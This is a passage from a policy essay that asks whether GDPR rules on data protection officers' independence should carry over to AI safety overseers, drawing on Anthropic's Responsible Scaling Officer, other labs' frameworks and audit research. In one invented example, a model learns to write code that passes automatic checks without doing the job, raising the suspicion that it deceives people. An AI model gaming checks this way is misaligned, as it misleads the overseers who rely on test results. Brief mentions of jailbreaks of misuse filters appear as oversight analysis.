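Article 38(3) of the GDPR protects the person an organisation appoints as DPO, not every employee who works on privacy. An equivalent rule for AI might protect one named safety officer and leave the researchers who run the tests with no special protection. A company could even comply by protecting a senior officer who rarely disagreed with it.

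If the rule did cover them, someone would still have to decide whether communicating with METR was one of their protected tasks. The law settles much of the equivalent question for DPOs, because Article 39 requires them to cooperate with the data protection authority. METR is not a regulator, and an AI company decides for itself what to share with it. A rule for AI safety overseers would therefore have to specify which outside bodies they may speak to, and about what. Otherwise, the company could define the protected tasks narrowly after an overseer had spoken to an outside body.

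The rule would not excuse every disclosure made on the job. DPOs have a duty of confidentiality under Article 38(5), and the Court of Justice accepted in Leistritz that a company may dismiss a DPO who does not carry out their tasks as the GDPR requires. OpenAI could argue that the researchers were free to talk to METR but mishandled sensitive information. The researchers could answer that the company was using its information policy to punish them for what they told METR. A DPO-style rule would allow both arguments, and the outcome would depend on what the researchers sent, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same.

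The largest difference might be who had to produce that evidence. Under the Brussels Labour Court's approach, OpenAI would have to prove that its reasons for the firings had nothing to do with the researchers' protected work. Its statement that the firings were not about safety would not be enough. OpenAI would probably have to show a court the findings of its investigation, in private if necessary.

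Even then, the court would decide only why OpenAI dismissed the three, not whether they were right about the risks or whether OpenAI should have shared more with METR. Even if the court found for OpenAI, the concern in their letter would remain, because colleagues who saw the dismissals may have become more reluctant to disagree, whatever the true reason was.

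## Does the data protection rule carry over to AI safety?

The GDPR does not stop a head of research at an AI company from also overseeing the safety of its models. Anyone who wants the DPO rule to apply there has to show that the reasons behind it hold for AI as well. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety overseer must review decisions about what a system is for and how the organisation builds, releases and runs it.
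2. Someone who takes those decisions cannot review them independently.
3. Independent review makes AI systems safer.
4. The gain in safety is worth more than the cost of keeping the jobs apart.

If all four are true, an AI safety overseer should have no operating duties.

EU law already settles most of this for DPOs. Article 39 requires the DPO to monitor how the organisation uses personal data, and the X-FAB judgment rules out second jobs that involve deciding why and how it does so. The Court of Justice didn't ask for evidence that independent DPOs protect data better, or weigh the drawbacks, because EU legislators had already required DPOs to be independent. The benefits and drawbacks of independence for AI safety overseers need separate evidence.

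The law firm BCLP's *Don’t ask your DPO to set their own homework* (2023) suggests that even companies that don't need a DPO could use the separation of incompatible responsibilities as a blueprint. The advice is about privacy teams, and it is based on the court's reasoning rather than on a comparison of companies that did and didn't separate these responsibilities.

### What the overseer has to review

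A DPO must check everything the organisation does with personal data, so almost any other job that involves deciding how to use such data will create a conflict of interests.

An AI safety overseer's task may be much narrower. Suppose a company asks an engineer to check, before each release, that staff ran the agreed tests for weapons-related abilities. The engineer also runs a small chatbot that answers questions about invoices. The engineer would have a conflict if they had designed the tests, but running the chatbot gives them no reason to misjudge whether somebody else ran the tests.

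The first premise fits overseers with a wide mandate, such as a head of safety who must say whether a model is fit for release. That person has to ask what the model learned from its training data, whether the tests were hard enough, whether the safeguards work and who will have access. Research leads, product managers and infrastructure staff each make some of the decisions behind these questions, so any of them who also served as head of safety would be reviewing part of their own work.

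### Who writes the mandate

An organisation can't shorten the list of tasks in Article 39. If its head of marketing is also its DPO, it can't remove the conflict by excluding marketing from the DPO's oversight. A company that wrote its own safety framework may be able to narrow its overseer's tasks in this way. It could appoint the head of research as safety overseer and have them check how customers use models but not how researchers train them. There would be no formal conflict, but nobody would review the training. A rule against conflicting jobs would therefore be easy to evade unless it also fixed the overseer's minimum tasks.

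The GDPR also gives rights to the people whose data an organisation holds. They can complain to the DPO or the regulator, and the organisation can't save money by waiving their rights. A framework that rests only on company policy gives outsiders no such rights. The company might say that it volunteered for the check and may design it as it likes. Companies design many internal controls as they like. If a firm lets one manager both set and check the travel budget, the firm itself bears any loss.

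This reply works when the company bears the loss. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, much of the loss falls on patients who had no say in how the developer checked the model. They are in much the same position as people whose data an organisation holds. This similarity is the best reason for carrying the DPO rule over to AI.

A conflict of interest can also be more dangerous without a statute. If a DPO overlooks a fault, a customer can still complain to a regulator that can order a change. If no regulator enforces a safety framework, the in-house overseer may be the only person checking whether the company did what it promised.

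But strict conditions may lead a company to have no overseer at all, as the Telenor case suggested. An overseer with a conflict of interest may be better than none, since even a head of research will catch some mistakes. Still, the company shouldn't present that person's approval to the public as an independent check.

### Approving instead of advising

Many AI safety overseers approve releases or vote on them, whereas a DPO only advises. This difference could strengthen or weaken the case for separation. It strengthens the case because nobody can correct an approver's biased judgment before the release goes ahead.

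The argument for applying the DPO rule to AI safety becomes weaker because the rule separates reviewing from deciding, as the Belgian erasure case showed. An overseer who approves releases is already deciding, even if they don't also lead research. Applied strictly, the rule's reasoning would take away their power to approve releases, so anyone who wants safety overseers to have a veto can't adopt the rule unchanged.

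An overcautious approver can also hold up a useful product for months, whereas managers can reject the advice of an overcautious DPO. If approvers are blamed for every accident but never for a delay, they have a reason to refuse too often. Giving them some responsibility for the product would balance those pressures. This is an argument for combining the jobs that hardly applies to DPOs.

A veto only helps if its holder is willing to use it, and a head of research who has promised the model by Monday has good reasons not to. Independence therefore still matters for an approver, even if the power to block a decision makes it less necessary than it is for a DPO, who has to persuade people.

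These points show that an approver isn't a reviewer in the DPO's sense, but it doesn't follow that the approver should also build the model. It makes more sense to treat approval as a separate operating decision, which somebody else should check afterwards. A large developer can assign building, approving and checking to different people. A company that can only separate two of these roles should keep the builder from approving, so that at least two people examine the model before its public release. If the approver is too cautious, the board can hear appeals against refusals.

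### Bias, distance and time

Builders can and should check their own work. The second premise is only that such a check isn't independent. A builder's own check may fall short for several reasons, which need different remedies.

*Bias* means that the reviewer wants a particular answer. A product manager may have a bonus that depends on the launch, and a researcher may be proud of a model that took a year to train. The company can reduce some of this bias without reassigning anyone, for example by dropping the bonus.

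*Lack of distance* affects even people who want to find the truth. Suppose an engineer builds a filter to block questions about making poisons and assumes that people will ask in English. When the engineer tests the filter, they write the test questions in English too. A bigger bonus for finding faults wouldn't help, because the engineer doesn't know what they have overlooked. The company needs the filter tested by someone who starts from different assumptions.

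Lack of time is a separate problem, as it is for DPOs, and the remedy is more hours or more staff. But reserving a fixed share of the week for oversight may not be enough if the overseer also has operating duties, because both jobs are busiest just before a release. Someone who spends half of each year on oversight could still have no time for it then.

Distance between builder and reviewer matters because it affects how many dangerous faults get past both. The chance of this happening to a given fault is the chance that the builder overlooks it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then misses it too. If builders overlook one fault in ten and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of those, one in a hundred gets through. Builders who review their own work may miss nearly all the faults they overlooked the first time, in which case the second check adds very little and almost one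 in ten still gets through.

Giving the reviewer a different job title doesn't lower *b* by itself. A reviewer who trained under the builder and uses the same tests might miss half of what the builder missed, in which case one fault in twenty would get through. The DPO rule forbids the reviewer to hold the builder's job, but it can't guarantee that the reviewer thinks differently.

Safety reviews would still leave room for bias if they relied on fixed tests with numerical limits, such as a maximum share of dangerous questions that a model may answer. Somebody has to choose the questions and decide how hard to try to make the model answer them. Experience with industrial pollution also suggests that people can misreport a number about as easily as an opinion.

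### What changes when the reviewer's income changes

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who measured pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

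Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half for a reform that ran for two years and had these parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
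- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, so the plant could neither withhold the money nor offer more work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants. Auditors had reported soot and dust from boilers as within the legal limit at 93% of plants, but 59% of the colleges' repeat readings were over it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

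The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Pollution at the reformed plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. A few extreme readings at unreformed plants account for part of it, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

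Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an unreformed one. It is hard to attribute this difference to the reform attracting more honest people. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, much of the false reporting stopped when the auditors' incentives changed.

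The experiment gives strong evidence that a reviewer's incentives can change both what the reviewer reports and what the reviewed organisation does. The sample was too small to test the parts of the reform separately, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

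The experiment also provides little evidence about people who hold two jobs, because the auditors had never run the plants they inspected and so were not reviewing their own decisions. Their conflict of interest came from depending on the plant for money. A DPO likewise depends on the controller for a salary, and an AI safety overseer who gave up all operating duties would still be on the developer's payroll. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for outside reviewers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays than for a DPO-style rule for employees.

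Better reports would not have reduced pollution if the plants had risked no punishment because of them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the sampled plants. Honest reports from an AI safety overseer would probably achieve much less if managers ignored them all.

A comparison of two teams within one company is closer to the in-house overseer's situation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency. At the agency, a team with a business role rated complex bundles of debt, and a separate team monitored the ratings. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so some separation inside a company may help. But nobody randomly assigned staff or ratings to the teams, and the monitoring team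 may have had other advantages, such as more recent information.

### Does a powerful risk officer make a bank safer?

Banks offer larger-scale evidence about in-house oversight. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether a strong risk department restrains traders and executives, who can earn large bonuses from risks that pay off for years and then cause a disaster. The study covers 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

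They built an index of each bank's risk management from its public filings for 1994 to 2009. Four of its six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee in charge of risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

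For each bank and year, the researchers then calculated the average loss on the 5% of trading days when the bank's shares did worst. They call this "tail risk", and it averaged 4.7% in the sample.

Banks with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with tail risk that was 5.4% lower in comparisons between banks and 13.2% lower in comparisons of the same bank over time. For a bank with average tail risk, that would mean losing about 4.4% or 4.1% on a typical bad day instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

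This doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more authority. The same data offer some support for that explanation, since banks that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole pattern, but they accepted that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

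The index also does not measure separation, because it records whether a bank had a risk officer and that officer's rank and pay, but not whether the officer also ran a trading desk. The researchers describe a chief risk officer as someone "exclusively charged" with managing risk across the company, which suggests a dedicated post, but they also counted equivalent functions. By 2008 every bank in the sample had such an officer, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another.

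Even the importance of rank is uncertain. In analyses that followed the same banks over time and measured the risk officer's relative pay and the board's oversight separately, neither had a statistically significant link with tail risk. In the crisis years, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight. These results offer little reassurance about a developer that gives its safety overseer a large salary and a seat among the executives but has a board that knows little about AI and seldom discusses it.

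The third premise is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the bank study compares overseers who helped build a system with those who did not.

An AI developer could make that comparison by assigning reviewers to models at random, some from the team that built the model and some from elsewhere, and then having outside experts look for faults that each group missed. Until somebody does this, the claim that running a system makes its safety overseer miss more faults rests mostly on reasoning about self-review and on evidence from other industries.

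### The case for combining the jobs

Separation is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. As an invented example, suppose a separate overseer and staff cost a developer €3 million a year, and a harmful release would cost the public €10 billion. Separation would cover its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of such a release by three in ten thousand. At a start-up whose chatbot suggests recipes, it might never prevent enough harm to be worth the same €3 million. A single rule for every organisation that uses AI would therefore be hard to justify.

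The calculation also assumes that separation lowers the risk. Critics can reasonably doubt that, because the people who know a model best are often the ones who built it. An outsider may not know which training data to ask about, or how to bring out an ability that the model doesn't show in ordinary use. In the earlier arithmetic, a builder might miss nine in ten of the faults they had already overlooked, and a less expert outsider might miss six in ten, so the outsider would still be more useful. But the outsider would miss every fault that only an insider could understand.

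Scarce expertise is a serious reason for combining roles, especially in a small team. If only one person at a company understands how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, making that person a full-time overseer means that nobody equally skilled will design the safeguards. The company could lose more safety from weaker safeguards than it gains from independent review. A large developer has less justification for combining the roles, because its expert can explain the model to a separate reviewer, answer questions and run tests the reviewer chose, while the reviewer makes the final judgment.

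*Early influence* is another advantage of a combined role. A reviewer who first sees a model in the week of its release can ask for little more than a delay or an extra filter. A year earlier, someone on the research team can suggest leaving dangerous material out of the training data, while that change is still easy to make. Privacy specialists value this kind of influence too. DPN Associates' *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, submitted as evidence to Parliament in May 2023, notes that DPOs often help to design products with privacy built in.

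That example also shows that early influence doesn't require a combined job. An AI safety overseer could attend the first design meeting and suggest alternatives without choosing the design. They would lose some detachment, because people grow attached to advice that others have followed, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht accepted that loss for DPOs. The overseer would have the builder's conflict of interest only if they also chose the design.

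*Authority* is harder to replace. A head of research can stop a training run with one message, while a separate overseer may have to write a memo that might go unread and wait for a meeting. An independent overseer whom nobody listens to could leave a company less safe than a powerful manager who takes safety seriously. The bank study gives some support to this concern, since the banks with lower risk tended to have risk officers with high rank and pay.

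### The UK's senior responsible individual

The UK government once proposed to base data protection on that kind of authority. After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, with its rules on DPOs. The *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* would have abolished the DPO and required certain organisations to appoint a "senior responsible individual" instead.

The bill reversed the GDPR's approach to seniority. The senior responsible individual would have had to belong to senior management, which the bill defined as people with significant roles in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The individual's tasks resembled a DPO's and included monitoring compliance, advising staff and cooperating with the regulator. But the individual would also have had to ensure that the organisation developed measures to comply with the law, so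 the same person would have been responsible for those measures and for monitoring whether they worked.

The bill dealt with conflicts one task at a time. If a task would create a conflict of interests, the senior responsible individual had to make sure somebody else did it. In choosing a stand-in, they had to consider qualifications and resources, and whether that person's involvement in everyday data processing would get in the way. The organisation could not dismiss or penalise the senior responsible individual or the stand-in for doing these tasks. It also had to make sure the stand-in received no instructions, except from the senior responsible individual where this involved no conflict.

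Supporters of the bill stressed that it would cut costs. According to UK Parliament's explanatory notes, organisations other than public bodies would not have needed to appoint anyone if all their processing was low-risk. A paper in UK Parliament's online records projected that the bill would leave small and micro businesses £100 million a year better off. That estimate covered the whole bill, so it doesn't show how much they would have saved by not having a DPO.

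DPN Associates, which represents the views of data protection professionals and consultants, expected an "inevitable and frequent conflict of interest" between the law and the organisation's commercial aims. It said heads of marketing and legal departments, finance directors, operating officers and chief executives would regularly face one. It also feared that companies would appoint somebody in name only because they sat on the board. It asked who would decide when the senior responsible individual had a conflict, since the bill seemed to leave that to the individual.

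These professionals had an interest in keeping the DPO, but they identified a real weakness. A manager who is too involved in a decision to judge it impartially may not notice the conflict of interest, so they may never hand the review to anyone else. If they do, the stand-in may be a subordinate hoping for a promotion.

The design was never tried. Llewellyn and Hewson explain in *The Data Use and Access Bill (Part 3)* that the bill had not passed when Parliament dissolved in May 2024 for a general election. The next government's bill left out the senior responsible individual and kept the DPO unchanged. Llewellyn and Hewson think the new government was very likely anxious to keep the EU's recognition of British data protection law, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK.

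That bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025. The UK government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, states that the Act amends the UK GDPR without replacing it. The UK regulator's guidance, the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), has since confirmed that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force. The UK therefore still has DPOs, but this is in large part because of an election and concern about trade with the EU, so it is weak evidence that a senior manager would have done the job badly.

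For AI safety, the British plan would suit some organisations better than others. A hospital's medical director might approve two or three AI tools a year among hundreds of other decisions. The director could oversee the rest of the hospital's AI and have a colleague stand in for those few reviews. At a company whose main product is an AI model, the chief technology officer would have a conflict over nearly every important review. The stand-in would do most of the overseer's work, with less authority than the officer who appointed them.

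A company can use both designs. The law firm Bristows' *Can your DPO also act as ‘Senior Responsible Individual’* (2023) noted that the DPO and the senior responsible individual would have had very different roles, and British companies that also operated in the EU might have needed both. An AI developer could likewise make a senior executive answerable for safety, with the power to stop a training run, and have somebody else review that executive's decisions and report to the board. The need for authority is a good reason to create the executive's role, but it doesn't require the executive to also be the reviewer.

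## AI companies: who oversees safety and what else they do

Anthropic has at least twice given its main safety oversight post, Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), to one of its most senior technical executives. The post is a good test of the DPO comparison because Anthropic has published the RSO's duties and named two people who have held the post.

### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy many times since 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

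Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the RSO has at least six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy when they are needed
- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
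- receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy.

A DPO would recognise some of this work, such as overseeing implementation. But a DPO can't approve or block anything, and the RSO can.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Its own specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose most of the directors. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies'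 models already pose much of the risk.

The RSO is therefore one of the decision-makers, and so has to review their own decisions even if they have no other job. Each risk report must cover the past as well as the future. If Anthropic began using a powerful new model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss how Anthropic made that decision and whether it still seems reasonable. The RSO will probably have approved the decision, and must then approve the report that assesses it.

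The power to interpret the policy causes a similar problem. Anthropic promises, for example, to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust" as its first set. Suppose engineers replace one filter with a cheaper one that stops more attacks of one kind and fewer of another. The RSO decides whether the new filter is "at least as robust" and also approves the release that depends on that decision. The board must approve any change to the promise that the RSO and the chief executive propose, but the policy doesn't require board approval for an interpretation.

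Anthropic has also tried an unusual reviewer, its own AI model Claude. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes. Claude may well notice errors that tired colleagues miss, but it is no more independent than the staff who wrote the draft, because Anthropic trained it and the assessment covers models of the same family.

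Anthropic needs someone other than the holder of this post as its independent reviewer. That doesn't mean the company designed the post badly, since somebody has to approve releases and decide what unclear rules mean.

### The two known holders

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer, was RSO for about the first year of the policy. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). McCandlish remained chief technology officer. Schuett's account of AI companies gives both men's executive titles as examples of roles at the top of the first line, which are responsible for research or products.

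It isn't clear whether Kaplan still holds the post. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor, but version 3.4 describes the RSO's duties without naming the RSO, so readers can't tell from the policy who approves Anthropic's models or what other work that person does. Staff can report a breach to the RSO or to at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO". This wording suggests that some executives do report to the RSO, and therefore that Anthropic still expects the RSO to be senior.

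Anthropic reviewed its own compliance at the end of McCandlish's year as RSO and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. In one area, its tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Some tests also left out standard ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. That last lapse is probably the most important, since a model that performs below its best in a test looks less dangerous than it is. Anthropic concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

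It then extended the time allowed between rounds of tests from three months to six. Its reason was that the shorter deadline had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

This record gives some support for having a technical executive as RSO. A company determined to look good would be unlikely to have disclosed a three-day delay, and the argument for fewer and better tests is sensible. But Anthropic judged for itself how serious its lapses were, and then relaxed a deadline it had missed. An independent reviewer might have reached the same conclusions, but outsiders would have had more reason to believe them.

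The October 2024 version also gave the RSO more room for judgment. It dropped tests fixed in advance and asked staff to make a case that a model was still far from a dangerous level of ability. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that safety measures would now depend on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", the chief executive and the RSO. Anthropic said that fixed tests may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

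Anthropic is probably right about the tests, since a test that was hard for 2023 models would be of little use in assessing 2026 models. But that makes the commenter's worry more serious. An approver who wants to release a model can't easily dismiss a failed test that somebody else set a year earlier. They can more easily be persuaded by a well-written case, particularly if their own researchers wrote it.

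Both known RSOs also share control of the company as co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of the company's public share offering, provides for the seven co-founders to hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a joint company. These matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The special share that carries these votes gives no right to profits.

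This reverses the usual worry about a DPO, who may be too weak to resist the chief executive. A co-founder with a share in those votes is much harder to bully or sack than an associate lawyer at Telenor, but also helps to control the company whose models need checking and probably cares a great deal about its success. Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from having any financial interest in the company. Its policy doesn't require this of the RSO, and could hardly require it of a founder.

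To decide whether McCandlish and Kaplan were in the position that the X-FAB judgment forbids for DPOs, the Court of Justice would look at what they decided in their other jobs. Anthropic's announcement gives only their titles. Kaplan could have directed the training of every model he approved, or he could have spent most of his time on long-term research. Under the Belgian authority's approach to department heads, Anthropic would have to show that they were not in the forbidden position.

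### Recommending and deciding at other companies

GovAI notes that safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The oversight roles that companies create may therefore influence later legal requirements. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI all published frameworks in 2025 that described who would review their models. Companies revise these documents often, so some of the arrangements may have changed.

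The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigned recommending and deciding to different people. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviewed the evidence about a model and recommended what to do. The chief executive or their delegate made the final decision, which a board committee could review and the board could reverse.

This is closer to the DPO model than Anthropic's arrangement is. Under the GDPR, a chief executive can have operating duties because the organisation is supposed to make its own decisions after hearing independent advice. At OpenAI, the other jobs that matter are therefore those of the advisory group's members. If several of them also lead model training, the chief executive hears from the people building the models both in that role and as safety advisers.

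Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company would draw up a plan to deal with the risk when tests suggested that a model was close to a dangerous level of ability. One or more internal councils would then approve the plan.

A committee can weaken a conflict of interests if only one of its nine members trained the model, because the other eight can outvote that person. But if all nine run models or products, the conflict extends to all of them, since each has a reason to be lenient with a colleague whose vote they will want later. It therefore makes sense to check who the other voters are and whether the member who built the model votes on it.

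Under Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation. An executive can be in charge of AI governance and a technical division at the same time, so this arrangement does not ensure that the decision is made independently of the product teams.

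Under Meta's framework of the same month, research and product teams examined the risks that remained after the company had added safeguards, and reviewers from other fields joined them where necessary. A leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The model's builders therefore openly took part in its review. This does no harm as long as someone else also examines the model, but the builders' opinion should not count as independent.

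xAI, in August 2025, used the term "risk owners" for people responsible for reducing particular risks. A risk owner belongs to the first line. Making one person answerable for the danger that a model might help with a cyberattack is useful, because otherwise everybody may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. But that person is badly placed to judge whether they have reduced the danger enough.

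### What SaferAI's scores measure

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave twelve companies' frameworks percentage scores on each of 65 criteria. The median score for having an executive dedicated to managing risk was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, presumably because of its RSO. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and at least one company's framework did not mention audit.

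SaferAI scored documents, not conduct. A company could score zero despite having an excellent, independent chief risk officer if its framework doesn't mention the post, or score well by describing an officer whom everybody ignores.

Anthropic scored highly for having a dedicated risk executive, but the last RSO it had announced by then was Kaplan, whom it had introduced as its chief science officer. A high score therefore doesn't rule out the executive having a second, very large job. A record of how Kaplan spent his time would show more about the RSO's independence than the policy does.

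The low scores for audit matter more when the overseer has operating duties. If a company really has no internal auditors, an approver's subordinates are probably the people best able to notice that the approver also led the work on the model.

### Applying the DPO test to three posts

For an AI safety overseer, the equivalent of determining the purposes and means of processing is deciding what a model is for and how the company builds, releases and runs it. Three invented but realistic jobs show how the test would work. In each, one person has operating duties and also vouches for safety.

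#### A chief scientist who approves releases

The chief scientist of an AI developer sets the research direction, chooses training methods and decides when a training run is finished. The same person also confirms before each release that the model is safe enough.

Almost everything that matters about the model's behaviour results from a decision the chief scientist made or accepted. Suppose the researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its code passed a set of automatic checks, and it learned to write code that passes the checks without doing the job. A safety tester finds this and wants to know whether the model also deceives people in other ways. Finding out could take two months, and if the answer is yes, the company may have to repeat part of the training with different rewards. The chief scientist, who chose the original rewards, has to decide whether the investigation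 is worth the time.

Even an honest chief scientist might get this wrong. They know the good reasons for the original choice and have seen many odd results turn out to be harmless, as this one may.

There is a serious argument that the chief scientist has no conflict of interests. A release is an operating decision, which companies normally expect managers to make. A hospital manager who buys software after hearing the DPO's advice does nothing improper, even if the purchase was the manager's own idea. Similarly, the chief scientist can approve a release as the person in charge, as long as the company doesn't also treat that approval as its independent safety check. The chief scientist may also understand the model better than anyone else who could do the job.

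A second signature from the chief executive would not provide the missing check, because the chief executive is responsible for the whole company, including its release dates and revenue. Chief executive is also the first post on the Working Party's list of those that may conflict with a DPO's. If both signatories want the release, each may rely on the other to object.

The answer would change if the chief scientist had not directed the work on the model under review. Some chief scientists run long-term research while another executive is in charge of the models that customers use. They could review those models with some detachment, though they would still be judging a close colleague's work and might own a lot of the company's shares. A company should be able to show which kind of chief scientist it has by listing who made the main training decisions for each model.

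#### A safeguards lead who certifies the misuse filters

The safeguards lead builds the filters that stop people from using a model to make weapons or break into computers. Before a release, the lead also certifies that the filters work well enough. This post seems safer at first than the chief scientist's, because both duties are about preventing harm.

But safeguards are part of the product. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 show how closely the two are connected. The company wanted four layers of protection:

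- Access controls would give different users different safeguards.
- Classifiers, AI models that sort text into harmless and dangerous, would check requests and answers as they came in.
- Slower and more thorough checks would follow afterwards.
- A response team would deal quickly with any new "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's limits.

The lead's decisions help determine things customers notice, such as how fast the service is, what it refuses to do and who can buy a less restricted version. Anthropic planned for the classifiers to check each answer while the model was still writing it, so that users would not have to wait. It also planned to adjust the safeguards for some partners after vetting them, so somebody would have to decide how much protection each of those partners could do without.

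The lead has to choose how strict to make the filter, a tradeoff that some invented figures can illustrate. A model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. On a strict setting, the filter stops 95 of the dangerous requests but also blocks 10,000 harmless ones, many of them from chemistry students. On a looser setting, it stops 80 dangerous requests and blocks 1,000 harmless ones. The looser setting therefore blocks 9,000 fewer harmless requests a day but lets 15 more dangerous ones through.

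Neither setting is obviously right. The lead, who hears from the sales team about angry customers, picks the looser one. A month later, the lead has to certify that the filter is adequate, which means deciding whether 20 dangerous requests a day are acceptable. The lead already decided that they were when choosing the setting. Deciding otherwise now would mean telling the company that its filter has been inadequate for a month.

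The best argument against calling this a conflict is that the lead wants the filters to work, and may support the strict setting more strongly than anyone else in the company. Specer, the Polish medical company, made a similar argument for its chairman, but it failed because people who share a goal can still miss their own mistakes. Another argument is that the lead may only be reporting a measurement, if the certificate just records that the filter stopped 80 of 100 test attacks and others decide whether that is enough.

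Outside attackers can also test a company's safeguards. Anthropic runs "bug bounties", which pay people for finding jailbreaks. It also aimed to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters as all the bounty hunters together. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met this goal. It had compared an automated attack system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

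An outside comparison of this kind constrains a safeguards lead, who would find it hard to certify that a filter is almost unbreakable when an outsider has just broken it. But under the original plan, Anthropic was to assess the goal through a report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'. That standard leaves plenty of room for judgment, and a safeguards lead would be the wrong person to make that judgment. The comparison also works only while outsiders keep attacking the filters. Anthropic's current policy lists bug bounties among the protections that it will maintain or improve on.

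The answer would change if a separate team chose the test attacks and the pass mark before seeing any results, and also signed the certificate. The safeguards lead would then be a builder whose work somebody else had checked. It would not be enough for the separate team to run tests the lead had written, because those tests would miss whatever the lead had overlooked.

It also matters who manages the two teams. In October 2024, some sub-teams of Anthropic's Alignment Science team developed stronger safety measures, while others tested models for signs of misbehaviour and ran a programme to stress-test the company's own assessments. This partly separates building from checking. But if the head of such a department signs the final certificate, that person still has a conflict of interest, because they are responsible for both the builders and the testers.

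#### An infrastructure lead who runs the monitoring logs

The infrastructure lead runs the computers on which a developer trains and uses its models. These computers automatically keep logs of who did what and when. The lead also uses the logs to report to senior managers on whether staff and AI systems have followed the safety rules.

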